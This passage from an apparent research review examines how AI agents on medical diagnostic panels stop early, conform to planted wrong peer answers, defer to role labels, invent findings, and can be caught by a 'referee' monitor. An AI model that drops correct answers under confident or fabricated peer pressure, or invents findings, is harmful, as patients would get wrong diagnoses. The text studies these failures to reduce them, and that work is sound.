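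Some descriptors, such as the past clot in the young man's history, carry medical information, and a panel that ignored them would make worse diagnoses. By Bayes' rule, a descriptor should change the diagnosis if it is more common in patients with one disease than in those with another, after allowing for everything else in the record. The woman with tuberculosis spoke only Spanish, which was at most a weak clue to whether she had lived somewhere the disease is common. It would have been better to ask where she had lived, and once the team knew, her language should have made no further difference.

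The effects of race and sex are harder to judge because some diseases are more common in some groups than in others. Wang and colleagues compared male and female patients using 118 cases in which sex should not matter medically. The race comparison needs the same care, because a change in triage when the patient's race changes is not necessarily an error.

However, the pattern of the changes makes a medical explanation unlikely. Differences in disease frequency should appear in particular diseases and sometimes go in the opposite direction, but Hispanic and Asian versions also received more urgent triage than White ones in nearly every combination. Black versions also tended to get more tests, scans, hospital admissions and pain relief. When the researchers had Qwen and Mistral agents explain their decisions, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing triage levels mentioned race. Mistral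 cited it as a risk factor eight times elsewhere, out of some 23,000 explanations. An agent's written reasons may be incomplete, but the 1,983 contained no medical justification for the differences and no sign that race had affected triage.

The models generally rated patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so rating Black patients as more urgent brought the versions with Black patients slightly closer to the hospital's levels in four of the five models. Wang and colleagues argue against seeing this shift as harmless or as a useful correction for past neglect, because emergency staff are limited, so moving one patient up delays another, and because care should depend on what the patient needs. If the models underrate urgency, the sensible remedy is to correct that for all patients.

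A practical test is to compare the panel's accuracy with and without the descriptor. In the triage study, panels that never saw the patient's race were about as accurate as those that did, although only 60 cases had a hospital triage level to compare with. Race was therefore safe to remove in that study. But the two versions of the young man's case differ only in the line about earlier illness, so without it no panel could tell the collapsed lung from the clot.

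## Experiments on stopping early and on agreeing with peers

A slanted case or an early wrong opinion does lasting harm only if the agents settle on an answer before later evidence can correct it. An agent may settle too soon on its own, or because its peers already agree. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, testing for early stopping in single models and for conformity by planting wrong answers among an agent's peers.

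### How readily one agent closes a case

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five models 500 MedQA questions and deleted the correct option from half of them. The instructions allowed the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. On the altered questions, the models still chose an answer 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the time. On questions from African medical schools, the range was 53% to 82%.

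After the correct option is deleted, the question still describes the patient in full, so the test shows whether a model will reject a list of diagnoses when none is right. This matters for a panel because the list often comes from another agent. If a first report on the woman with tuberculosis had offered heart failure, pneumonia and a blood clot, an agent that always picks from the list would have missed the tuberculosis. Some of the errors may come from a lack of knowledge, though, since a model that doesn't know the correct answer can't notice that it is missing.

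A stricter instruction required the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. It reduced the average rate of wrongly answering from about 70% to 48%. For four of the models, accuracy on the unaltered questions fell by only about one point. Grok 3's rate of wrongly answering fell most, from 75% to 29%, but it also lost more correct answers.

Handler and colleagues also used open-ended health questions, with a language model judging the replies. When physicians had marked a question as lacking necessary context but showing no sign of danger, the models answered without asking for more in 73% to 96% of cases. When the question suggested an emergency, they failed to urge prompt care in only 5% to 36%. The models seem to detect danger much better than missing information, which is a problem when a serious disease looks routine.

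Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, more directly tested the decision to stop. They split 1,050 published case reports into single findings, about 26 per case, and revealed them one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, and choosing ended the case. Three other models had marked the first finding at which only one diagnosis remained possible, on average the 21st. The researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed.

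Of the nine models tested, Qwen3-8B answered before this point in 99% of cases and Kimi-K2.5 in 16%. Extended reasoning made early answers more common in all seven models that ran with it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 25% to 97%, and the accuracy of its submitted diagnoses fell from 71% to 29%.

The researchers then returned to the cases that each model had answered early and wrongly, and gave the model the findings up to and including the decisive one. The right diagnosis now ranked first in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model. So in roughly half or more of their early errors, the models could identify the disease but had answered before seeing the evidence they needed. When the researchers blocked early answers, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points.

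The ranking test probably overstates the models' performance, because the researchers left the earlier wrong answer out of the conversation. It shows what a model would conclude without seeing that answer, but an agent that had already told the other agents the diagnosis was heart failure might give the same evidence less weight.

The standard is also strict, since an early answer counts as premature even when it is right, as 47% of Qwen3.8-27B's early answers were, and the test does not penalize waiting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two Kimi models made the opposite mistake, never answering in 31% to 37% of cases. The rates also depend heavily on how a model is run. Kimi-K2.6 answered early in 17% of cases in the main experiment and in 50% in a later comparison.

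An agent that has to request evidence can close a case too early by ceasing to ask for it. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds. The models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, often without obtaining the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that obtained more information were more accurate (correlation 0.69), but this may be because better models ask better questions.

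Braitsch and colleagues also report anchoring. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete, 212 were still not fully correct in the last round. That figure probably overstates anchoring, because the last round required a more exact diagnosis, and a model that had found the right disease but omitted its genetic subtype was still not fully correct. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight initial errors.

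### Two peers who give the same wrong answer

Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Catching Agents*, isolated the effect of peer agreement. The agent they tested answered each case twice, once alone and once after seeing the answers of one or two peers. The researchers had written the peers' answers in advance, and all of them named the same wrong option. They called the share of cases in which the agent gave that option its adoption rate, and defined contagion as a difference:

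contagion = adoption rate with peers − adoption rate alone

An agent that gives the wrong answer in 43% of cases alone and in 97% with peers has a contagion of 54 percentage points. Subtracting the agent's solo error rate excludes the mistakes it would have made anyway.

In 20 cases where a single peer gave a wrong answer to a MedQA question, the agent never adopted it. When two peers gave the same wrong answer, the agent adopted it in 15 of 40 cases, including 12 where it had answered correctly on its own. The samples are small, but chance would rarely produce such a difference (P = 0.001 by Fisher's exact test). The peers gave no reasons, so their agreement was the only support the agent saw for the wrong answer.

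The researchers then varied how the peers spoke and what instructions the agent had. The last two rows of the table show results for harder questions, which helps explain their higher starting point.

| Change | Cases | Adoption before | Adoption after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one peer to two | 20 and 40 | 0% | 38% |
| From hedged to confident statements | 100 | 14% | 42% |
| From no special instruction to critical review | 120 | 64% | 12% |
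| From no warning to a warning that peers may be wrong | 120 | 64% | 37% |

The agent adopted the wrong answer more often when its peers sounded sure. In 29 cases it did so only when they sounded sure, and in one case only when they hedged.

A single peer could mislead the agent by citing details from the patient's case. The agent adopted the wrong answer 73% of the time when one peer supported it this way and 85% when two did. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues conclude that adding a second peer matters and the rationale does not. But both appear to matter about equally in their results, because replacing two peers' case-specific reasons with generic ones also lowered the rate by about 12 points. The result of 0 in 20 therefore applies to a single peer who gives only an answer.

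The instruction to review critically also worked on two other sets of questions, though less well, reducing adoption of the peers' answers from 74% to 28% on medical entrance-exam questions and from 72% to 37% on chest X-ray reports. However, all the peers in these tests were wrong, so an agent that ignored everyone would have scored perfectly. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured both how well models resist wrong peers and how willingly they accept corrections from right ones. It found that instructions favoring a model's own answer make it reject right and wrong peers alike. The agents whose adoption rate dropped from 64% to 12% may therefore also reject useful corrections, which would matter most in cases they get wrong on their own.

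Contagion was stronger with images. When two peers presented as radiologists gave a wrong yes-or-no reading of a chest X-ray, the agent gave the same wrong reading for at least 97% of 35 films, compared with 40% to 46% when it read them alone, so contagion was 54 to 57 points. The films came from only ten patients, and allowing for this gives a 95% interval of 36 to 68 points for the 54-point figure. Each film carried a small added mark, such as a watermark. On a second set of films, making the watermark three times as visible did not increase contagion, so the peers rather than the mark seem to have caused the change.

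In another test, the agent had to say whether a medical device was present in each of 150 unaltered films, all of which showed one. It answered correctly for 143 when working alone, but was wrong on 92 after two senior radiologists gave the wrong answer. Agents predicting whether intensive-care patients would survive followed two senior peers in all 115 cases where the researchers scored a response.

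The imaging figures warrant some caution. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so an agent that doubts its first answer can only switch to the other one. An independent rerun on one set of X-rays also gave different outcomes for about half of 417 cases. The researchers attribute this to a software library that drew the added marks differently.

The imaging experiments are the stronger test in one respect, though, because the researchers measured how often the agent was wrong when it worked alone. For the text questions, they chose a wrong option that the agent had not picked on its own, so the rate for that option without peers was zero by design. Any later move to that option counted as contagion, whatever caused it. The 0 in 20 result is some evidence that adding a message did not by itself cause such moves.

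All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or its smaller version, Flash-Lite, both from 2025. The peers were scripts that could not answer questions, change their position or bring up new findings. A real panel might spread errors less, because a colleague who is wrong may back down. It might also spread them more, because a wrong colleague who doesn't back down can keep arguing.

### Asking the agent again in private

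Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also built a monitor, which they call a referee, to tell whether an agent agreed with its peers or gave in to them. It identifies the answer that most peers gave, then puts the case to the agent again without the discussion. If the agent sided with its peers in the discussion but answers differently without it, the referee flags the earlier answer as adopted.

The researchers tested the referee on discussions with wrong peers and on others in which both peers were right. On MedQA, it caught all 15 adopted wrong answers and raised 7 false alarms in the 65 other cases. The perfect detection is partly a result of the test's design, because the private question repeats the isolated condition that defined adoption. On X-rays, where this was less of a problem, the referee caught 75% to 79% of adopted answers and raised false alarms in 13% to 21% of the other cases.

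All seven false alarms on MedQA came from discussions in which the peers were right, so the agent's private answer must have been wrong, and the agent corrected it after reading theirs. The referee correctly detected the peers' influence, but that influence improved the answer. A panel that automatically restored the private answer after every flag would undo such corrections. Treating a flag as a reason to reopen the case would be safer.

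The referee also needs the agent's private answers to be stable. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question three times and found that 22% of the pairs of answers differed. With such a model, the referee would flag some answers that changed because the model was inconsistent rather than because its peers influenced it.

A simpler monitor, a model that read only the transcript, caught 14 of the 15 adopted answers on MedQA with no false alarms. On X-rays it performed no better than flagging every agreement, because its prompt did not include the image. The paper's abstract claims that only an independent private check catches adoption, which fits the X-ray results but not the text results.

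### Unanimous and divided advice

*ROUNDS* tests how models respond when outside opinion is divided. Seven models received all the findings for 1,035 cases, gave a diagnosis, and then read an opinion that added no clinical facts. In one version, several experienced clinicians agreed on a wrong disease, and in another, several neighbors without medical training did. In four others, five clinicians split between the wrong disease and the right one. The table gives final accuracy for one general model (GPT-5-mini) and two medically trained ones.

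| Opinion the model reads | GPT-5-mini | MedGemma-27B | Med42-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 61% | 46% |
| Neighbors, all wrong | 73% | 62% | 42% |
| Clinicians, all wrong | 59% | 25% | 8% |
| Four wrong, one right | 64% | 40% | 20% |
| Three wrong, two right | 72% | 53% | 38% |
| Two wrong, three right | 82% | 75% | 55% |
| One wrong, four right | 90% | 87% | 85% |

The neighbors had little effect on the models' answers, so a bare request to reconsider cannot explain the losses. Unanimous clinicians caused much larger losses, especially in the medical models. When GPT-5-mini abandoned a correct diagnosis, it gave a wrong one in 116 cases and abstained in only 43, although the instructions allowed it to abstain. In 88% of the wrong revisions, it named the disease the clinicians had suggested.

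One dissenting clinician raised accuracy in all seven models, partly because the dissenter named the right disease. In a control experiment, GPT-5-mini scored 59% when the advice named only the wrong disease and 83% when it named both the right and wrong diseases without saying how many clinicians supported each. Adding that only one of the five clinicians favored the right disease canceled most of this gain, lowering accuracy to 62%. In an exploratory run on 50 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lone dissenter did not improve accuracy.

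The way votes are presented to a model can also affect its accuracy. With one correct dissenter, Qwen3.8-27B was right in 46% of 200 cases when a single sentence summarized the votes, and in 64% when each clinician made a separate statement. GPT-5-mini showed almost no difference. For some models, then, reducing a discussion to a vote count may weaken the influence of a correct minority opinion.

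The number of colleagues had a similar effect in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, by Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026). They started with 216 exam-style cases that GPT-4o had answered correctly. When one physician named a wrong answer, GPT-4o switched to a wrong answer 1.4% of the time. When three physicians agreed on it, GPT-4o switched 22% of the time. Adding a statement that the current clinical guideline supported GPT-4o's original answer reduced the 22% to 0.7%, though GPT-4o could not check the guideline.

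Explanations changed GPT-4o's answers more often than appeals to authority did. A wrong answer presented without an explanation or an authority changed 1.2% of its correct answers. Attributing the wrong answer to an authority raised this to 3.8%, while adding a fabricated but plausible explanation, without the authority, raised it to 31%. When GPT-4o was initially wrong, valid explanations corrected 94% of its errors, compared with 20% for the right answer alone. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The gap between 94% and 31% suggests that GPT-4o had some ability to do so, but the two figures come from different cases, and a model may be easier to persuade when it is already wrong.

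### How many changes are conformity

To separate conformity from changes that agents would have made anyway, Hao and colleagues ran three versions of the second round, all starting from the same first answers. Each GPT-4o agent reconsidered alone in the first version, saw its four peers' answers in the second, and saw both their answers and their reasons in the third. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a general exam set. The researchers used only those on which the five agents had disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

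Agents changed their answers in 47% of the pairs after seeing their peers' answers, but more than half of these agents also changed when they reconsidered alone. An agent counted as conforming if it kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing its peers' choices. Of the agents that kept their answers when alone, 29% conformed. Another group switched to a peer's answer only when it came with reasons.

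| When the agent changed | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after also seeing their reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

When agents conformed to their peers, they corrected slightly more answers than they spoiled, and a third of the time they replaced one wrong answer with another. The outcome depended heavily on whether anyone in the group had the right answer. Among agents whose answers were wrong and stable when they worked alone, 49% had no correct peer to learn from. In a separate test with planted answers, accuracy was 6% with no correct peer among four, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. The first correct peer added only 8 percentage points, whereas in *ROUNDS* one correct clinician among five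 added 12 to 22 points for five of the seven models.

Discussion did not make the majority vote more accurate than reconsidering alone. The vote was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions after the first answers, and on 77.35% both after agents reconsidered alone and after they read their peers' answers and reasons. Reading peers' responses used 57% more text. The study covers only one round of exchange and no clinical cases, and its rates vary widely by model. When they reconsidered alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents changed 12% of their answers to disputed questions, while Qwen3-Plus agents changed 74%.

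Hao and colleagues then identified the agents most likely to follow their peers and instructed them to think independently. These agents adopted fewer wrong answers from their peers but also fewer right ones, with no detectable gain in accuracy. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) also says that peer influence can help by pooling information or harm by suppressing a good minority view. It found that language models moved toward their peers' positions more strongly than people did.

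### When following peers is reasonable

Changing an answer because others disagree is often correct. Suppose an agent and its peers each choose correctly between two diagnoses 80% of the time, as in the earlier calculations. If the agent concludes that the patient has tuberculosis, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. If one peer says heart failure, the odds become even, so the agent has no reason to switch. If a second peer independently says heart failure too, the odds become 4 to 1 for heart failure, making it the better answer. If the second peer only copied the first, the odds stay even.

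By this arithmetic, ignoring one peer and often following two is roughly what a sensible agent would do if it believed its peers were independent. The agents in that experiment could not have known that a script had written the answers. The prompts in *ROUNDS* even described the clinicians as having reviewed the case independently. If each were right 80% of the time, a four-to-one majority would outweigh the agent's own opinion by 16 to 1. The majority was wrong only because the researchers made it wrong. These experiments show how much damage a wrong consensus can do, but they don't show that the agents reasoned badly from the information they had.

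Following peers is harder to justify when they are copies of the same model reading the same record, because a second copy's answer adds little information to the first's. A peer's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether it is right, so an agent gains little by following confident peers three times as often as hesitant ones. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, when GPT-4o received a physician's answer without reasons, its stated confidence averaged about 90 out of 100 for wrong decisions and about 92 for right ones.

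When a colleague gives a reason, the agent has something to check. If a colleague writes that the heart ultrasound was normal, an agent leaning toward heart failure can look for the result in the record and consider whether its diagnosis still fits. If two colleagues write only "heart failure," an agent leaning toward tuberculosis can still ask what they make of the weight loss and the infliximab. If it switches before anyone answers, it accepts the diagnosis without checking it. Fabricated explanations can also be persuasive, so the agent has to check the argument against the patient's findings, not just judge whether it sounds plausible.

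In a panel that stops when everyone agrees, such a switch also ends the discussion. It removes the last sign of doubt and can leave a silent agreement, in which no agent has challenged the answer. This link between conformity and early stopping is an inference, because the agent could not request another test in the peer experiments and had no peers in the stopping experiments. Researchers could test it by adding two peers to the cases Feng and colleagues used, having them name a wrong diagnosis after the first few findings, and counting how many more findings the agent waited for.

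## Audits of panel discussions

In the contagion experiments, researchers planted the wrong answers that misled the agents. Finding out how often agents are misled in similar ways without interference requires reading the logs of ordinary discussions. Logs also show how a panel reached its answer, which its accuracy score doesn't. Suppose two panels correctly diagnose heart failure, one because an agent looked up the heart ultrasound and the other because three agents repeated the handover. Both are scored as correct, but only the first would have noticed if the ultrasound had been normal. When a panel is wrong, the logs can show whether no agent thought of the right disease or one agent named it and the synthesizer dropped it.

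MedAgentAudit, by Zhu and colleagues, divides panel work into comprehension, discussion and synthesis. The team first posted it in October 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It covers 14,400 cases and six panel designs, including MedAgents and MDAgents, all using 2025 models.

### How the audit worked

The cases came from six sets of multiple-choice questions. Three sets were text: MedQA, the harder MedXpertQA, and PubMedQA, where the questions are about what a research abstract supports. The other three had questions about pathology slides, X-rays and other medical images.

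Zhu and colleagues collected 3,600 logs to build a list of failure types. GPT-5.2, given the correct answers, labeled the errors it detected in 720 of them, and two clinical experts merged its labels into ten types. The list therefore depends on which errors GPT-5.2 detected in a fifth of the logs. As a check, two experts independently marked 360 other logs. They agreed fairly well (an average kappa of 0.76) and found no failures outside the ten types.

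For the main audit, the researchers ran every panel design with four different models on 100 questions from each set. All the agents in a panel ran on the same model. An automated auditor running on Gemini 3 Flash read each discussion at fixed steps, without intervening, and judged whether each type of failure had occurred. About 1,900 of the cases contained no discussion to audit because MDAgents had sent them to a single agent.

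The table gives the share of cases with at least one flag. The last column is an interpretation and not part of the audit.

| Failure | Cases flagged | Cases audited | Nearest bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads or invents a finding | 16.63% | 12,451 | Anchoring, if others build on it |
| Agent ignores the image or text it needs | 4.59% | 12,451 | Premature closure |
| Panel lacks the right specialty | 22.71% | 2,871 | None |
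| Agent reasons generically despite its specialist role | 42.73% | 12,451 | None |
| Agent repeats initial views | 98.42% | 9,815 | Anchoring |
| Agents leave contradictory claims unresolved | 9.33% | 9,815 | Premature closure |
| Synthesizer drops a correct minority answer | 5.11% | 10,056 | Premature closure |
| Synthesizer defers to a role label or style of writing | 28.76% | 10,056 | Premature closure |
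| Synthesizer overlooks incompatible reasons | 5.48% | 10,056 | Premature closure |
| Answer changes between rounds without new information | 18.53% | 545 | None |

No failure type matches framing, because a log records only one version of a case.

Repetition only loosely resembles anchoring, because these panels had the whole case from the start and the only later information was what other agents wrote. Five of the types describe ways of accepting an answer without checking it, which is close to premature closure, but none of them records whether the panel considered other diagnoses.

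The case counts in the audit's tables measure early stopping more directly. MedAgents and two other designs, ColaCare and MAC, can end a discussion as soon as the agents agree. Of the 7,185 cases these three designs handled, 92% ended after one round and only 545 went to a second.

That was often harmless, since the panels in the audit got 89% of MedQA questions right. But on MedXpertQA, the three designs gave 681 wrong answers to 1,200 questions, and only 148 of the 1,200 discussions reached a second round. At least 533 of the wrong answers, or 78%, came from panels that stopped after the first round. Another round might not have corrected them. These counts also don't show how many were silent agreements, which the next section covers.

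### One misread label

In one logged case, a panel had to decide whether a picture of an anatomical specimen showed the petrous portion of the temporal bone, the dense part of the skull around the inner ear. The panel used the MAC design, in which all the agents act as general medical experts and a supervisor decides whether they agree. It ran on Qwen3-VL, a small model that can read images.

In the first round, one agent chose the right option but misread the picture. It mistook the white rectangular label on a post-mortem specimen for a surgical clamp and described the scene as a surgical exposure. No other agent corrected the description, later discussion built on it, and the panel unanimously chose the wrong answer.

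A score sheet would record only a unanimous wrong answer. The log also contains a correct first answer and a false finding that the supervisor could have checked against the picture. Much the same happened after the handover in the tuberculosis case.

The log doesn't prove that the imaginary clamp caused the change of answer. To test that, a researcher could correct the description, rerun the rest of the discussion and see whether the agents kept the right answer. The example is clearer than most because Zhu and colleagues chose their examples from cases where the clinicians agreed with the auditor.

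The auditor flagged a misread or invented finding in 29% of image cases and 5% of text cases. The rate was 58% for Qwen3-VL on images and 1% for GPT-5.2 on text, so the overall rate of 16.63% is a poor guide to any particular panel's rate.

Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate on images, at 8%, but the auditor also ran on Gemini 3 Flash. If the panel and the auditor misread an image in the same way, the audit would miss the error.

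The false findings often persisted into later rounds. For pathology images, the share of individual analyses with a false finding was 17.5% in the first round and 26.5% in the second. These figures come from different sets of cases, because most discussions had ended before the second round.

### What the failure rates mean

The auditor flagged repetition in 98.42% of cases, but a case counts if a single agent repeats itself once. It flagged 86.89% of the individual steps it checked, and most cases had at least three such steps, so nearly every case was bound to get a flag. The rate was 100% for MedAgents, whose agents vote on whether a report matches their own opinion, which is close to an instruction to repeat it.

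Repetition was also about equally common on easy and hard questions. The rate was 99.0% on MedQA, where the panels were usually right, and 98.5% on MedXpertQA, where they were right only 42% of the time. Because the repetition label fits nearly every case, it cannot separate good discussions from bad ones, and an agent that is right has good reason to repeat itself.

Some repetition is harmful. One PubMedQA question was whether ultrasound before the puncture makes it easier to place a tube in the internal jugular vein. The study found no difference in 188 patients and a benefit in the other 52, so the right answer was "maybe". Three specialist agents answered "yes" because of the benefit in the smaller group. A reviewing agent then repeated their point and added general remarks about good practice.

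In another discussion, about inserting breathing tubes in helicopters, an agent changed its answer during review after noticing that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two tubes that went into the esophagus. It is useful to distinguish agents that go back to the source from agents that don't, but the repetition label is too broad to do this.

The auditor flagged deference in 28.76% of cases, meaning that the synthesizer accepted a claim because of who made it. In one case, about a CT scan of the pelvis, two specialists stayed with answer A, but the synthesizer followed the agent labeled Radiology and gave answer B. The title added no knowledge here, unlike in a hospital, where deferring to a radiologist about a scan can be sensible.

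However, the label's definition also includes favoring long answers full of jargon, and the auditor applied it to 25% of MAC cases even though MAC's agents have no specialist titles. The rate again differed greatly by model and type of question, at 3% for GPT-5.2 on text and 64% for GLM-4.6V on images.

Zhu and colleagues emphasize that deference grew as discussions went on. The synthesizer deferred in 35.30% of 4,802 first-round cases, 63.23% of 310 second-round cases and 68.75% of 96 third-round cases. But the discussions that continued were mainly the contested ones, in which a synthesizer has more opportunities to take sides.

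The mix of models doesn't explain the rise in deference. If each model had the same share of cases in the second round as in the first, the second-round rate would still be about 62%. Deference also rose within MedAgents, from 42.4% to 69.6%. The first-round rate for the 310 cases that continued is missing. If it was already near 63%, the extra discussion did not make the synthesizer more deferential. The project's logs are public, so someone could check this.

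Selection could account for nearly all of another reported increase. Synthesizers overlooked incompatible reasons in 3.39% of first rounds (163 cases) and 53.23% of second rounds. If all 163 were among the 310 cases that went to a second round, the rate in that group was already 53% in the first round.

The auditor found that the synthesizer dropped a correct minority view in 5.11% of cases. On one scan, for example, only the agent in the radiology role noticed enlarged ventricles, and the synthesizer sided with the two agents who read them as normal. The 5.11% figure understates the risk that a correct dissenter is overruled, because most of the cases probably had no correct dissenter. A better measure would be how often the panel got the case wrong when a minority was right. It would also help to know how often the synthesizer rightly overruled a mistaken minority.

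### How far to trust the auditor

Zhu and colleagues had clinicians check 400 of the auditor's judgments, half of which were flags. Three clinicians reviewed each judgment, and the majority decided. They rejected 48 of the 200 flags, including 7 of the 20 for deference and 6 of the 20 for suppressed minority opinions. They also found six failures that the auditor had missed.

Applying those proportions to the whole audit would lower the deference rate from 29% to about 19% and the suppression rate from 5.1% to about 3.6%. These corrections are rough, partly because the clinicians judged single steps rather than whole cases and agreed only moderately about deference (a kappa of 0.48). They could also see the correct answer, which makes it easier to find fault with a discussion that went wrong.

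The corrected rates would be too low if the auditor missed failures. The clinicians found no missed suppression among 20 unflagged examples, but that would happen more than a third of the time even if one in every 20 unflagged examples contained it. At that rate of misses, the corrected suppression rate would be about 8%, not 3.6%.

### Did the panels answer better?

Zhu and colleagues also gave each question to a single model. When their results are pooled, the single models were right 73.7% of the time and the panels 73.3%. The panel did better than the same model working alone in 57 of 144 comparisons, equally well in 17 and worse in 70. Each comparison used about 100 questions, so many of the differences are probably due to chance.

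Results were more consistent on some question sets. All six panel designs improved on Gemini 3 Flash's 69% on one set of radiology questions, scoring 72% to 79%. On PubMedQA, all six scored 67% to 72%, below the 77% that GPT-5.2 scored alone.

Designs with fewer flags were not reliably more accurate. HealthcareAgent, a design in which separate agents review a first analysis for safety, had the lowest deference rate (11%) and the lowest accuracy (70%). MedAgents had the highest deference rate (49%) and an accuracy of 73%. The designs differ in too many ways for this to show that deference is harmless. A fairer test would compare flagged and unflagged discussions of the same question, which would hold question difficulty constant.

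### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Agents can agree on an answer and still contradict each other about why it is right. In one MedAgentAudit case, three specialist agents chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The synthesizer attributed the differences to terminology.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give an example in which three agents all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat that is causing symptoms. One explains that the drug stimulates a receptor in the heart, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. Only the second explanation is correct. The recommendation is right, but agents that misunderstand how the drug works might not recognize a patient who shouldn't receive it.

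To measure this, Wang and Yang split each agent's explanation into steps and matched every step with the closest step from every other agent that gave the same answer. One program checked whether the two steps contradicted each other, and another scored how similar they were in meaning. Three agents running on Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, answered about 500 questions from each of two medical datasets, before and after one round of debate.

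| | MedQA, before | MedQA, after | MedThink-Bench, before | MedThink-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that contradict | 10.4% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.4% |
| Similarity of steps (1 = same meaning) | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.801 | 0.769 |

Debate removed most of the visible contradictions between agents but made their explanations slightly less alike, a pattern Wang and Yang call the consistency illusion.

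The fall in contradictions may not be real. About 15% of the questions, mostly hard ones, dropped out after the debate because no two agents gave the same answer. When Wang and Yang made the worst-case assumption about them, the contradiction rate rose to 18% on MedQA and 19% on MedThink-Bench, higher than for agents that had not debated.

They consider the loss of alignment more robust because debate's combined score stayed low under the same worst-case assumption. But that assumption can only lower the score, so a proper test would make the opposite one. If the missing questions had scored 0.98, the top of the range in a sample that people rated, debate would do at least as well as independent voting on both sets. Scores that high are unlikely for hard questions, but this shows how much the result depends on the missing questions. On MedQA, the effect on the combined score was too small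 to distinguish from zero even without this problem.

Similarity is also not always desirable. If one specialist suspects tuberculosis because of the infliximab and another because of the nodules on the CT scan, their explanations differ but support each other. Two agents that copied the same sentence would get a higher similarity score but add less information. Three annotators' ratings of 50 pairs of explanations correlated only weakly with the similarity score (0.31).

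The same caution applies to Wang and Yang's proposed remedy, which requires every agent to name a medical fact for each claim and state whether it agrees with another agent's claim. Similarity after debate on MedQA rose to 0.912, but part of that gain probably comes from the shared format, which raised similarity to 0.835 before the agents exchanged any messages. Contradictions remained at 9.8%, well above the 3.5% for ordinary debate. That may be a good sign, since agents that have to take a position are less able to leave a disagreement unstated.

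### Evidence from patient care

Both audits used questions with known answers rather than following panels that were helping to treat patients. Zhu and colleagues note that such questions leave out changing test results, patients' preferences and communication among staff. They think panels connected to hospital records, or working directly with clinicians, may fail in ways their ten types don't cover, and they propose simulating care next. The audits' percentages therefore don't estimate how often a panel would anchor or close too early on a ward.

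Some evidence on how AI advice affects doctors comes from prepared cases rather than panels. In a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026), 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning when GPT-4o's advice was sound and 73.3% when its advice for half the cases contained planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read it may have been larger.

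A doctor's opinion can also influence the AI. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases and either gave their own diagnoses first or saw the AI's first. Their reasoning scores were similar, at 82% and 85%. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, an AI that had seen the physician's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the two lists overlapped completely 3% of the time.

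If a panel behaved the same way, a doctor who typed "probably heart failure" into the case might get that diagnosis back from several agents and mistake it for independent confirmation. Bihorac suggests that a hospital considering a diagnostic tool have the doctor and the AI each record a first impression before seeing the other's, then watch what happens when they disagree. A panel's log would need to include the doctor's first opinion and each agent's, so that a later reader could tell who had influenced whom.

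## Tests of agents assigned to disagree or to check for bias

Most of the audited panels that could stop on agreement did so after one round, so an obvious remedy is to assign one agent to disagree. Human committees have long done this by asking a member to play devil's advocate. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether the assigned role works as well as real disagreement. People who faced a colleague with a sincere minority view came up with more and better solutions to the problem under discussion than people whose colleague was playing a part.

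A similar distinction can be drawn for language models, though it is unclear whether they can be sincere. An agent disagrees genuinely if it reached a different diagnosis before anyone told it to object, as the two junior residents did in the tuberculosis case. An assigned agent objects regardless of what it would have concluded alone. The main medical studies, including Ke and colleagues' replay of misdiagnoses, all use assigned dissent, and none compares it with genuine disagreement.

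### The Catfish Agent

In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a medical panel around an assigned dissenter. They call this dissenter the Catfish Agent, after a story in which a catfish keeps a tank of sardines moving and therefore alive. They cite Nemeth's experiment as an inspiration, although its result favored sincere dissenters over assigned ones.

The Catfish Agent is meant to prevent silent agreement, where nobody challenges the panel's answer. Silent agreement can occur even when the agents disagree at the start. In one published example, they first chose different options, said nothing in the discussion that followed, and ended with a wrong answer.

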